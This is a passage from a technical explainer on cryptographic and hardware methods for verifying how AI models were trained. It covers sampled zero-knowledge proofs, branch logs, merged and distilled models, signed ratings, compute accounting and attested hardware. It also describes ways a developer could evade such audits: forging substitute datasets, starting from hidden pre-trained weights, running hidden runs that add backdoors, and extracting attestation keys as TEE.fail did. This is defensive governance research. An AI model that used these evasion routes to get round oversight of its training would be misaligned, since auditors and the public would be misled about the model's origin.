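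Even one step of a large model may need more computing power than the referee has, so each provider lists every operation in the disputed step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation for which the providers agree on the inputs but not on the outputs, and repeats only that one. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A provider cannot substitute a different list at this stage, because the checkpoint's hash is the Merkle root of the original list.

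Verde guarantees the right result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them report the same false result, no dispute begins. The client also pays for the entire run at least twice. Arun and colleagues note that this is still far cheaper than a cryptographic proof, which they estimate costs at least 10,000 times as much as the computation itself. But a developer of a leading model would have to find a second organization with a comparable computing cluster and trust it with the data and code.

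### A sampled design for the largest runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to keep the data and code secret by having the developer prove the sampled steps. Nobody has built the system. It would work as follows:

- Before training, the developer publishes the commitment to the specification, data and starting weights, and proves that the run starts from them.
- At every step, the GPUs hash six sets of values in each layer, including the layer's input and output. The developer publishes these hashes as a chain.
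- The auditor signs the end of the chain, which fixes everything before it, and only then reveals the random number that selects the steps to prove.
- For a selected step, the developer loads the saved weights and repeats the computation on GPUs to recover the intermediate values.
- A zkVM takes these values as hidden inputs. It checks that they match the published hashes, recomputes a random sample of the operations and compares the results.

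The auditor receives only the proof. In the full design, the auditor also records hashes of the traffic between the developer's machines, as outside evidence that the computation took place.

The developer can also prove that a running total has stayed within a limit. The most immediate use would be to show that a training run has not passed a legal threshold such as 10²⁵ operations. Sampling suits this kind of claim because a developer would have to misstate many steps to hide a large part of the computation.

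The design samples training steps, then operations within each sampled step. One matrix product in the 405-billion-parameter model has about 34 million entries. If the zkVM recomputed 1,000 of them, it would almost certainly detect an error if 1 percent were wrong, but would have only a 0.003 percent chance if a single entry were wrong. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point to the PCP theorem, a result in complexity theory that lets a verifier check a proof by reading a few random places in it. But the theorem requires the prover to rewrite the proof in a redundant form that spreads any error widely. Values taken directly from a GPU lack the redundancy that polynomials provide in a STARK.

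For a training run that costs $100 million, the researchers estimate these additional costs:

| Part of the design | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the steps repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on a model with 7 billion parameters |
| Hashing the intermediate values | $0.5–1.5 million | Assumes faster software; a test version added 1.6 to 3.3 percent to the training time |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps | Less than $0.1 million | 81 terabytes |

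The total is about 2 to 10 percent of the training cost, excluding the cost of making the proofs. The storage estimate assumes that the auditor asks about recent steps. To prove an older step, the developer would have to keep far more weights or repeat the training from an earlier checkpoint.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable first version to take about 36 months, and list 13 open problems. The design covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many leading models depend on two techniques it does not yet cover: mixture-of-experts, in which a model uses a small part of its weights for each token, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own output.

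### Proofs about the finished model

The amount of work in every method so far depends on the number of steps, the number of checks or both. A proof about the finished model avoids this dependence. In 2025, cryptographers proposed proving that a model is close to the best possible one for the committed data, a property they call optimum vicinity.

The toy model y = wx shows the idea. On the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), the gradients add up to

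(w − 2) + 2 × (2w − 3) = 5w − 8

The loss is lowest where the gradient, 5w − 8, is zero, at w = 1.6. The gradient equals 5 × (w − 1.6), so the distance from the best weight is a fifth of the gradient's size. If a developer with w = 1.59 proves that the gradient is −0.05, the verifier can conclude that the weight is within 0.01 of the best weight. The proof covers one gradient over the data, however many training steps the developer took.

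It also limits how much a dishonest developer can gain by choosing the random seed, because all seeds have to lead to nearly the same weight. But an honest developer who trained for only two steps, and ended at 0.72, could not make such a proof, since the gradient there is −4.4. The method also requires a loss with a single lowest point and enough curvature that a small gradient means the weights are close to that point. Linear and logistic regression can meet these conditions. A deep neural network generally has many sets of weights with low loss, and a small gradient does not show that any of them is close.

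Liang and colleagues instead prove a committed language model's score on text that the auditor reveals only after the commitment, so the developer cannot tune the model to it. The auditor decides in advance what to measure and which results are acceptable. The proof covers a single run of the model on the text. The auditor can also change the text or the last part of the calculation to compare how well the model predicts text about two groups of people, or to test whether it refuses harmful requests.

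For inputs of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report these costs on one A100 GPU:

| | Models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Making the proof | 41–59 seconds | 131 seconds |
| Checking the proof | Less than half a second | Less than half a second |

The developer must also commit to the weights once per model, which takes a little over two minutes per billion parameters. The proving times are sums of separate measurements and estimates for the main operations, made with artificial numbers of the right size, not timings of a complete proof for a real model. Softmax accounted for more than half of the proving time in the smaller models.

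*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists these times beside VeriLoRA's, but the two systems prove different things. VeriLoRA needs a proof for every update, while Liang and colleagues' system needs one proof for the whole model, which doesn't cover any of the updates.

An auditor can use a model's score to check whether training achieved its purpose. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who required a loss below 1.1 could reject a contractor's model that had not been trained effectively on such text. But the score would not show which data the contractor used, and Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate does not guarantee a model's provenance.

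## Restarts, branches, merged models and outside feedback

The proofs described so far treat a run as a single sequence of steps from the starting weights to the released model. But published logs of large runs record failures, returns to old checkpoints and manual changes, and developers often build the released model by combining several others.

### What the logs of real runs contain

The fullest recent record is *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), which documents six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has 375 billion parameters and was pre-trained for 450,000 steps. The training program saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and a monitor checked every 30 minutes for spikes, or sudden jumps, in the loss. After a spike, the run usually resumed from the latest checkpoint. In 40 cases it went back further, by up to 4,217 steps.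 The 7-billion-parameter model's run once went back 22,124 steps.

Near step 199,555, the large model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Across ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked again within a few steps. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run then resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a restart from step 200,000 worked.

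Such retries would be useless in the repeatable training that many proof designs require, because a run that goes back and uses the same batches would hit the same spike every time. If the K2 team changed neither the data nor the settings, its later attempts probably succeeded because of small differences in rounding. A developer with repeatable steps would have to change something on purpose, and the proof would have to allow for the change.

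One such change is to skip data. Google's engineers saw about 20 loss spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. According to *COPUS* (2026), they went back about 100 steps each time and skipped the data that had triggered the spike. Another change is to lower the learning rate before restarting, as Meta's OPT team did. But skipping data may not remove the cause of the spikes. In an experiment in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), the training program skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average, and restored an earlier optimizer state. The spikes came back later, which suggests that the weights and optimizer memory were unstable regardless of the batch.

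Some runs proceed without rollbacks. *BioMatrix* (2026) reports a run of about 36,400 steps in which the loss recovered from every spike without intervention. Rollbacks can also follow a faulty save, rather than a spike. In *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a faulty save ruined the checkpoint at step 3,009 of a 120-billion-parameter model, so the next stage began from step 2,909. The logs therefore contain about a hundred step numbers twice, with different data each time. The released model comes from step 5,161, although the log continues to step 5,184.

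The open-research project Marin published an unusually frank account of training a 32-billion-parameter model. The run began on processors that Google could reclaim at any time, and later moved to older ones reserved for the project, as Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes. The team changed the run repeatedly:

| Step | Change |
|---|---|
| 18,500 | Cut the batch from 8,192 to 7,680 sequences, to divide it among three groups of processors instead of four |
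| 21,010 | Restored the old batch size on the new hardware |
| About 56,400 | Set a tighter limit on the size of gradients |
| About 72,200 | Added a limit on the size of updates, then switched it off by accident for a few thousand steps |
| 80,000 | Tried a rebuilt optimizer state and a different optimizer, abandoned both, returned to step 80,000 and changed the design of the attention layers |
| 192,000 | Found test questions from a mathematics benchmark in the data of the last 32,000 steps, returned to step 160,000 and repeated that phase with cleaner data |

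A specification fixed before training would have covered only the first 18,500 steps. Each later change would have needed a declaration in the proof, like the program changes discussed earlier. A declaration can show when the team changed a setting and what the new value was, but not whether the team had a good reason. Declaring the settings would also have exposed the accident, because the first step without the declared limit would have had no valid proof.

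Some interventions can be part of the transition rule from the start. Marin's program skipped any update whose size was more than two standard deviations above the average of recent updates. A proof can show that this rule was followed if the state includes the sizes of the last 128 updates. The attempt to rebuild the optimizer memory by hand would have been much harder to accept, because a developer who can write anything into that memory can set the next weights to any value, as the momentum trick showed. The reconstruction would therefore need its own proof. The K2 team discarded the optimizer memory between its two pre-training phases, and a proof can easily show that the new memory starts at zero.

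Most developers publish far less. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, an account of training the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, criticizes published reports for showing only what worked. The SmolLM3 team had to restart training after a trillion tokens because of a bug in how it split the model across GPUs. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* reports that experiments and debugging took over 160,000 GPU-hours, more than half as many as the final run.

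### One log, many branches

A training record is append-only if its keeper can add entries but can't change or remove old ones. The log of events can be append-only even when the model's states don't form a single sequence. For example, returning to an old checkpoint adds an entry to the log and gives the old state a second successor.

Suppose a run reaches step 1,000 and the loss spikes. The developer returns to step 900, skips the 100 batches that led to the spike, and trains on to step 2,000. With a prime marking states on the new branch, the log contains these entries, among others:

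| Log entry | Starts from | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | S₈₉₉ | Train on batch 900 | S₉₀₀ |
| 1,000 | S₉₉₉ | Train on batch 1,000 | S₁₀₀₀ |
| 1,001 | S₉₀₀ | Skip batches 901 to 1,000 | S₉₀₀ with the data position moved to 1,001 |
| 1,002 | The result of entry 1,001 | Train on batch 1,001 | S′₉₀₁ |
| 2,101 | S′₁₉₉₉ | Train on batch 2,100 | S′₂₀₀₀ |

Each log entry needs two hashes. The hash of the previous entry fixes the order of events, and the hash of the starting state fixes the model's lineage. While training runs without interruption, both point to the previous entry. If training goes back to the result of entry 900 after entry 1,000 is logged, entry 1,001 contains the hash of entry 1,000 and the hash of the state that entry 900 produced.

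The log contains 2,100 training steps. A proof of the final model follows the starting states back from S′₂₀₀₀ and leaves out the 100 steps that ended in the spike. It covers the other 2,000 steps, 900 from before the return (batches 1 to 900) and 1,100 from after it (batches 1,001 to 2,100). *K2-V2* (2025), the report on the K2 team's previous model, similarly reconstructs its "clean" run by joining the checkpoints that led to the final model. Bitcoin's header proofs also leave out valid blocks from losing chains.

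Leaving out the abandoned steps is correct for a claim that the final weights did not come from batches 901 to 1,000, but misleading for a claim about how much computation the developer used. Marin reports a training total of 6.437 trillion tokens for its final model. This excludes 1.074 trillion tokens in the abandoned last phase and about 0.02 trillion in the recovery attempts, which together would add 17 percent. A proof that a developer stayed under a legal limit on computation may therefore have to cover every branch, and the verifier also needs some assurance that the log lists them all.

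An abandoned branch can also affect the final model through the people who read its results. Marin's team chose new data for the last phase because the model from the abandoned phase did badly on mathematics, so that model influenced the final weights even though they don't descend from it.

The skip needs its own rule, because the state S₉₀₀ records 901 as the next batch and a jump to 1,001 breaks the ordinary transition rule. If the rule allowed any jump, a developer could commit to a balanced dataset and skip everything on one side of a question. The proof could list all skips publicly and let the verifier judge them. It could also allow a skip only after a spike that meets a fixed test, such as the limit of seven standard deviations. The developer would then have to prove the abandoned steps too, to show that the spike occurred, so the proof would cover all 2,100 steps.

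### Proofs with several parents

Along any one branch, each state still has a single parent, and the recursive proofs described earlier work without change. A merged model has several parents. Proof-carrying data, which the cryptographers Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer introduced in 2010, extends recursion to this case. Every state travels with its own proof. If a new state z comes from parents z₁ to zₖ and a new input x, its proof establishes that:

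- The rule permits z as a result of combining z₁ to zₖ with x.
- For each parent, the checking program accepts the proof that came with it.

When each state has one parent, this is the chain of step proofs. The rule must also specify which states may enter without a proof, such as the committed starting weights.

Media companies already keep similarly structured records. Balan and colleagues describe C2PA, a standard for signed records of how someone made an image or other file. Each record lists the source files as ingredients, which can have records of their own, so the records form a graph. The signatures establish who made each statement, and proof-carrying data would also establish that the computation at each point of the graph was correct.

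Averaging is the simplest merge. In the four-step toy run, the weight was 0.84 after three steps and 1.10 after four, and the average is 0.97. In hundredths, the proof has to show that 2 × 97 = 84 + 110. With elliptic-curve commitments, and leaving out the random factors that hide the values, anyone can check this from the commitments alone:

g⁸⁴ × g¹¹⁰ = (g⁹⁷)²

For a large model, the proof would also have to check how the computer rounded each average. This is still far less work than proving a training step.

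The K2 team averaged four checkpoints, 1,500 steps apart, from the end of its largest model's pre-training. Each has its own proof, but the four share almost all of their history. If the proof of the average added up their step counts, the total would be 445,500 + 447,000 + 448,500 + 450,000 = 1,791,000 steps instead of 450,000. Any running total, including one used to enforce a limit on computation, has to count shared history only once.

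Later, the team trained five copies of the model by reinforcement learning, each for different skills, and merged them. For most of the weights, it averaged the changes over only the copies that had changed the weight by more than 0.00001. Suppose a weight was 1.0 before the split, one copy raised it by 0.4, another raised it by 0.2, and three left it unchanged. The merged weight is 1.3, whereas a plain average would give 1.12. The proof therefore needs six parents (the five copies and the model they came from) and has to check the threshold comparison for every weight.

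For the attention matrices, the team used a more complicated rule that first splits each matrix into factors. A developer could supply the factors as hidden inputs and prove that they have the required form and multiply back to the original matrix, within a stated error. It wouldn't have to prove how it found them.

Proofs of merging already exist in federated learning, where several parties train on their own data and share only model updates. Balan and colleagues describe martFL, in which the buyer of the updates proves that it combined them in committed proportions. In another system, PTDFL, each participant proves its own gradient, and the others check the proof before using the gradient.

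A company may fine-tune a base model whose developer never proved its origin. The rule can reject such a parent, or accept it and put its hash in the public output as an unproved input. Later proofs must then list that hash too. Suppose company A releases a base model without a proof, company B fine-tunes it with one, and company C merges B's model with its own. Unless C's proof still lists A's weights as unproved, a customer could assume the whole history was proved. Balan and colleagues mention a proposal in which the base model's developer signs a commitment to the model and the fine-tuner proves that it holds a valid signature. This would show who released the base model, but not how they trained it.

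### Learning from another model's text

In distillation, a student model trains on the output of a teacher model. The teacher's weights never become part of the student's state, so the student's lineage traces to the teacher through the training data. The K2 team generated its fine-tuning data mainly with two other developers' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. About 10 trillion tokens of K2's pre-training data were also synthetic.

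When a student model trains on text generated by a teacher model, a proof of the student's training steps shows only that the text was in the committed dataset. A developer could truthfully prove that the dataset doesn't contain a certain book, even if the teacher had trained on the book and retold it chapter by chapter. To include the teacher in the lineage, the developer must also prove that the committed teacher produced each text from a given prompt and random seed. The teacher then becomes a parent of the dataset, and any history proved for the teacher becomes part of the student's history.

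One forward pass can check a finished text, because a transformer computes the probabilities for all positions at once. Liang and colleagues estimated that proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model would take 131 seconds per 512 tokens. At that rate, proofs for the 280 billion tokens in the main phase of K2's fine-tuning would take about 2,300 GPU-years. The student's developer also can't make such proofs without the teacher's weights, which many companies keep secret. The teacher's provider could instead sign every text it generates, which takes very little computation but requires the verifier to trust the provider.

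### Scores, search results and human ratings

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts at a task, so nobody can commit to the training data before the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the model's weights and a committed random seed determine each attempt, so a proof can check the stored text. The proof must also fix the scoring method and the older copy of the model that many training methods use to limit how far the new one drifts. They recommend starting with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as whether a program passes its tests.

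Many tasks also depend on something outside the computation. When the K2 team trained one of its five copies to search the web, about 84 percent of the text in a typical attempt came from the search tools. A transition rule cannot determine what a search engine returned on a particular day, and the same query may return something different later. Long attempts could also finish after the weights had changed, so a proof would have to record which version of the model produced each attempt.

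A proof can cover the scoring when a reward model (a network trained to imitate human preferences) gives the score. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VRMaaS* with reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to make and 2 to 5 seconds to check. Even at 50 seconds each, proofs for a million scores would take 19 months if made one after another. The system ties each proof to a particular request, because otherwise a developer could attach a valid proof to a different response and it would still pass. The proof doesn't show that the reward model is any good, and it doesn't cover the conversion of text into the network's input numbers.

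Human ratings don't come from a computation that a developer could prove. The developer can commit to a list of ratings and prove that training used them, but it may have invented the list. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study this kind of problem in general. They treat the outside source, such as a physician, a laboratory or the web, as an oracle, a function that both sides can query but neither can compute. They ask whether a prover can always show, without revealing its private data, that a computation used the oracle's real answers.

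In the random oracle model, where an oracle answers queries with random bits that stay fixed, they prove that no method works for every such computation. Their example is a table of random zeros and ones in which the prover claims to know a row of only zeros. With three-digit labels, the table has eight rows, from 000 to 111, and three columns. Each row has a 1 in 8 chance of being all zeros, so the chance that no row is all zeros is (7/8)⁸, or 34 percent. For long labels, that chance is about 37 percent, and any all-zero row is practically impossible to find by searching. The prover's secret is the row's label, which anyone asking the oracle about that row has to give.

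Suppose no row is all zeros. A cheating prover picks a row at random, say 101, and behaves as an honest prover would if that row were all zeros. The verifier can detect the lie only by querying the oracle about row 101. If it queries only other rows, it sees the same messages and answers as in an honest proof, so it must either accept the false claim or reject a true one. A reliable verifier therefore has to query the secret row, and so has to learn the secret. Extra computing time does not help, and neither does a second prover who argues against the first, as in the AI-safety method called debate.

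The theorem rules out a general method, although a private proof may still be possible for some uses of outside answers. But private conversations that people have rated present a similar difficulty. To check that a rating is genuine, the verifier would have to show the conversation to the rater and ask again.

Chiesa and colleagues also show that digital signatures solve the problem. The oracle signs each question together with its answer. The developer keeps the questions, answers and signatures as hidden inputs, and proves that the computation used these answers and that every signature is valid. The proof involves no calls to the oracle, so an ordinary zero-knowledge proof is enough. It can be quick to check and needs no cryptographic assumption beyond a secure hash function.

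For human feedback, the rater or the company that employs them would sign the prompt, the model's responses and the rating. A laboratory could sign its measurements, and trusted hardware could sign the output of a database or another model. The signer sees the private questions, and the verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and protect its key. A valid signature does not show that the rater read the responses carefully.

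The construction also assumes that the same question always gets the same answer, which is not true of people. A developer could put one question to ten raters, collect ten genuine signatures and train on only the three answers it liked. To address this, the rating company could number its signed answers and sign the final count. The proof could then require the developer to account for every numbered answer, including those it chose not to use.

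## Showing that the proved run is the run that happened

A developer can prove that every step, branch and merge in a training history follows the rules and still mislead the verifier, because the model may have reached its weights in another way. Bitcoin clients face a similar problem, since anyone can build a valid chain of headers, and they solve it with information from outside the proof.

### How a client picks Bitcoin's chain

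The client's software contains the hash of Bitcoin's first block, so it rejects any chain that starts elsewhere. Among the remaining chains, it picks the one with the most total work. Finding a header with target T takes about 2²⁵⁶ / T hashes on average, and the client adds these numbers up for each chain. It would pick a chain of 30 blocks that took 5,000 hashes each, for a total of 150,000, over a chain of 100 blocks that took 1,000 each, for a total of 100,000. Work spent on one block cannot count toward a competing one.

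Hazync, the system that proves whole Bitcoin blocks, shows why a proof needs a known starting point. Its provers get their data from an archive. Defenwcyke explains that a dishonest archive cannot invent a block without mining one, but it can supply a false Merkle root for the list of unspent coins. The prover will then make a valid proof that starts from an invented list rather than Bitcoin's real one.

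The false proof can never be part of a proof that starts at the first block, because the roots would not match. Hazync's checking program therefore has three possible results: valid from the first block, valid but starting in the middle, and invalid. Defenwcyke also advises users to compare the hash of the last proved block with the hash shown on a public block explorer, a website that displays Bitcoin's blocks.

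Training has no counterpart to these tests. Each run has its own starting weights, so verifiers have no first state that they all know. The amount of computation doesn't identify the right run either, since a company may use more computation to train a model it never releases than to train the one it sells.

### Other histories with the same result

The toy run went from 0 to 0.72 by training on (1, 2) and (2, 3). Suppose the developer had no right to use those examples and wants a different history. From a starting weight of 0, one step on an example (x, y) gives a weight of 0.1xy, so any example with xy = 7.2 will do. The developer can choose (1, 7.2), (2, 3.6) or (3, 2.4). With the first, the equation in hundredths is

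10 × 72 = 10 × 0 − 1 × (1 × 0 − 100 × 7.2)

and both sides are 720. The developer commits to (1, 7.2) as the dataset and proves this step. The proof is valid, and its final commitment matches the released model. It shows that the developer knows a path from 0 to 0.72, but not that the model took that path.

The developer could also commit to 0.72 as the starting weight and train on (1, 0.72). The prediction is already right, so the gradient is zero and the weight never changes. A valid proof could cover 10,000 such steps, even though the model learned everything before the first step. This works at any scale, since a developer could take a few tiny steps from a fully trained large model and prove only those.

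Working backward from a finished model to an invented dataset is much harder when the model has many weights. Most of the research on this question concerns requests to delete personal data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) considers a developer who must retrain a model without a certain record but wants to keep the old model. In the training log, the developer replaces every batch that contained the record with one that gives nearly the same update. To find each replacement, the developer draws many random batches from the rest of the data and keeps the closest match.

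Thudi and colleagues concluded that neither the final weights nor the full series of checkpoints can prove that a run did not use a particular record. An auditor can only check that the developer followed a suitable procedure, and Thudi and colleagues suggested using verifiable computation for this.

Later researchers disputed how well the replacement works. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no second set of examples can produce exactly the same update. In a model with two weights, two sets can produce the same update if, for example, four examples have the gradients (3, 0), (0, 3), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The first two have the same average as the last two, so an auditor could not tell which pair the step used. Such coincidences become rarer with more weights, because more numbers have to match. The conditions held at every checkpoint the researchers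 sampled, including some that earlier work had judged forgeable. The researchers also found that small errors in the updates grow during training and lead to noticeably different models.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the errors from replaced batches with the differences that arise when an honest auditor repeats a step. They tested four networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters:

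| What the forger replaces | Number format | Error compared with the largest honest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Every example in the batch | 32-bit, or 16-bit with 11 significant digits | At least 10,000 times as large |
| Every example in the batch | BF16 | About 100 times as large |
| One example | 32-bit, or 16-bit with 11 significant digits | About 10 to nearly 100,000 times as large |
| One example in 100 | BF16 | Similar, or about 10 times as large |

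An auditor with a well-chosen tolerance would catch most of these forgeries. The hardest to catch is the replacement of a single example in a large batch, because the other examples hide its effect. This is easiest when the model already predicts the example well, since its gradient is then small. Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. When Suliman and colleagues repeated a step on the same type of GPU, the results differed by around 10⁻⁸. Between two types, the difference reached 10⁻⁶, so an auditor who set the tolerance using one type could reject an honest developer who used another.

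### Running the substitute history

An edited log fails a proof with exact rounding rules, because the replacement batches do not produce exactly the recorded weights. But the developer can train again on the replacement batches and release the new model instead, which may be almost the same as the old one. This second run did take place and every step in it is exact, so its proof is valid.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, point out that proofs of training do not by themselves prevent this. A developer who controls the random choice of batches can pick ones that imitate the deleted record. The easiest way is to use a "gradient replica", a different example with almost the same gradient, such as a near-copy. They propose a zero-knowledge proof that compares each example's gradient with the deleted record's to reveal any replicas. They leave open what to do about the replicas,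 because these may belong to people who want their data to stay in.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare substitutes are when there are no such copies. For smooth models, the share of all possible data points that imitate a given gradient to within ε shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of values in a data point, and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the point hardly affects the gradient. If d is 12 and r is 2, making the tolerance ten times stricter leaves at most about 1/100,000 as many substitutes. A forger is therefore unlikely to find one by chance in ordinary data. Dixit and colleagues expect that specially made substitutes would look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect them.

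However, rare substitutes can still be easy to construct. The points with xy = 7.2 form a curve with no area, yet finding one takes a single division. The example (1, 7.2) looks odd beside (1, 2) and (2, 3), but an auditor who receives only a zero-knowledge proof cannot see it, so the proof would have to include the statistical test.

### When this is feasible for large models

A simple count suggests that unrelated batches will not produce exactly the same update in a large language model. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 2 to the power of 270 million possible batches of 16 million tokens. An update to 405 billion weights, at 16 bits each, has about 2 to the power of 6.5 trillion possible values. If updates were spread evenly over these values, the chance that any other batch gave the same update would be negligible.

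Real updates are not spread evenly, and some exact matches have simple causes. One batch may contain a copy of text in another, or the training program may ignore some text. OLMo, a family of open language models, uses a filter that excludes a chunk of text from the loss if a short sequence of tokens repeats at least 32 times in a row. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that added known documents to the data of an OLMo 2 model. The filter excluded 43 of the added chunks. Two of the documents had no effect on the weights because each appeared just once, in a single chunk that the filter excluded. A developer could replace them in the record with any other text that the filter excludes, and the proof would still be valid.

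Near-copies are a more serious problem, because web data contains many of them and a proof of absence covers only the exact record. Distillation can also pass information from forbidden data to a model whose training record doesn't include that data. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) considers a developer who fine-tunes a teacher model on an online clinic's private conversations between patients and doctors, then uses the teacher to train the released model on conversations generated by ChatGPT. The paper finds that distinctive words from the clinic's conversations still appear in the released model's output.

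For large models, an invented dataset that leads exactly to finished weights is therefore unlikely. A developer who wants to mislead can more easily start from trained weights, use near-copies, or train a teacher model first. In each case the proved run happened, but the proof leaves out the part of the training history that matters.

### Fixing the run before it starts

A developer can show that a commitment existed before a certain time by publishing it where nobody can change the date. One way is to put its hash in a Bitcoin transaction. Including a recent block's hash in the commitment shows that it did not exist much earlier. If a training specification contains the hash of block 900,000 and its own hash appears in block 900,010, the developer completed it in the roughly 100 minutes between the two blocks. The verifier has to trust that nobody has rewritten the Bitcoin chain since then.

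Sharma uses a public ledger in this way for the bank that suspects a company of training on stolen records. The bank publishes its commitment before training begins, so it cannot later add records it finds in the company's dataset.

A timestamp shows when a developer made a commitment, but not whether any training happened before it. The toy developer could secretly train to 0.72, find the example (1, 7.2), publish a commitment to it and wait a day before presenting the proof. A developer could also publish a hundred commitments and later open only the most convenient one. To prevent this, each run needs a number in a public register, and the developer has to account for the runs it abandons.

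Public randomness closes the first gap. The developer commits to the data and settings, then waits for a random value that nobody could have predicted, such as the hash of a later Bitcoin block. The random value determines the starting weights and the order of the data, and the proof checks that the run used both. Suppose the toy developer has committed to (1, 7.2) and the random value gives a starting weight of 0.3. The step then leads to

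0.3 − 0.1 × (0.3 − 7.2) = 0.99

To reach 0.72, the developer would need the example (1, 4.5), but it is too late to change the data or to start at 0.72. In a large model, random starting weights also rule out hidden earlier training.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud had earlier proposed, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, that the developer verifiably commit to the random seed in advance. This stops the developer from changing the seed later, but the developer can still try many seeds before committing to one, unless the seed is set by a public source of randomness.

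Wang and colleagues choose batches with a verifiable random function, which lets the owner of a secret key compute a number from an input and lets anyone with the matching public key check it. With a dataset of 1,024 examples, a developer who has to delete one example can choose from about 3.3 × 10²³ batches of ten. If the function chooses, the developer gets only 103 batches in each pass through the data. Their published formula has a small error. It takes the remainder after dividing by one less than the size of the dataset, so it can never select every example. The developer must also fix the key before learning the input, or it could try many keys to get the batches it wants.

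The verifier now has to trust the source of randomness. For example, a Bitcoin miner who dislikes a block's hash can discard the block and try again, though the miner forfeits the block reward. The method also assumes that the run starts from scratch, so it does not cover the base model in fine-tuning.

An auditor can also choose the first batch directly. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes its commitments, and the auditor then sends a list of random positions in the dataset. The developer trains for one step on exactly those records and proves the whole step. The resulting weights begin the public record of the run. The developer could not have prepared this step in advance because it did not know which records the auditor would pick.

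The first step shows that the developer has the committed data and can run the declared procedure on it, but gives no information about the later steps. The developer could also pass off trained weights as the starting weights, unless it is required to derive the starting weights from public randomness. The verifier must trust the auditor not to reveal the positions in advance.

### Observing the machines

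The developer makes all of these commitments and could invent a consistent set for computations that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want outside evidence from the network. Large training runs use many machines, which exchange weights and gradients at every step. In the stronger version of their design, the auditor installs a passive device that copies this traffic and hashes it into a Merkle tree. If the auditor later asks about a step, the developer reruns it, reconstructs the messages and proves that they match the recorded hashes.

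The weaker version uses programmable network cards that the developer's data center may already have. Each card signs the hashes of the traffic it handles. This version is easier to install, but the verifier has to trust the card's maker and the card's software instead of the auditor's own device. The authors recommend it only as a temporary measure and consider the physical device necessary against powerful opponents.

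Both versions miss the traffic between GPUs inside one machine. There is no standard way yet to match the data on the cables with the numbers in the model, which the paper calls an open problem. The observations also cover only the machines the auditor knows about. A developer could do a second run in another building, and the traffic from the first run would still match its proof.

Compute accounting addresses such hidden runs by tracking what every chip does. Scher and Thiergart describe a data center that keeps a register of its chips' activities and lets a verifier check the entries, for instance by repeating some of the work. The operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

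A cluster of 10,000 GPUs operating for 100 days provides 24 million GPU-hours. If the verifier confirms what the GPUs did for 23.5 million of those hours, half a million remain unaccounted for. That is far too little for a second training run of ten million GPU-hours, but enough to fine-tune a model many times. Compute accounting can therefore rule out a hidden run of that size much more easily than a small one that adds a backdoor or stolen data.

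This method comes closest to Bitcoin's use of work, because a GPU-hour spent on the declared run can't be spent on another. But anyone can calculate Bitcoin's total work from the headers, whereas counting GPU-hours requires people to find the GPUs. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras to check that none are removed. Chips could also report their location in messages signed with a secret key, but anyone who extracts the key can fake the location.

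Developers may also spread one run over many small data centers, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small ones. As another way to limit hidden runs, Scher and Thiergart propose restricting how fast data can flow into and out of a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but an outside connection too slow for exchanging gradients. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires sending far less data.

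### Signed records and trusted hardware

A developer can publish a signed list of everything that went into a model, similar to a manufacturer's bill of materials. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* discusses such lists. If the list later turns out to be false, the signer cannot deny having made it. Signatures from outsiders are stronger evidence, because a developer would need their help to lie. A data supplier could sign for the files it delivered, and a cloud company could sign for the GPU-hours it sold. The verifier then has to trust these companies and their record-keeping. Scher and Thiergart recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers, since employees may know about runs that don't appear in any record.

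A chip with trusted hardware can sign the record of a training run. It runs the program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the computer's owner cannot access. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a built-in key, a process called attestation. An attested training run would provide evidence that a particular program processed particular data. It would run at close to normal speed and need no proof of the arithmetic, but the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key.

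Recent attacks have weakened that assumption. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000. By placing the device between a server's processor and its memory, they extracted keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With these keys, an attacker could make AI computations on an NVIDIA GPU appear protected when they were not.

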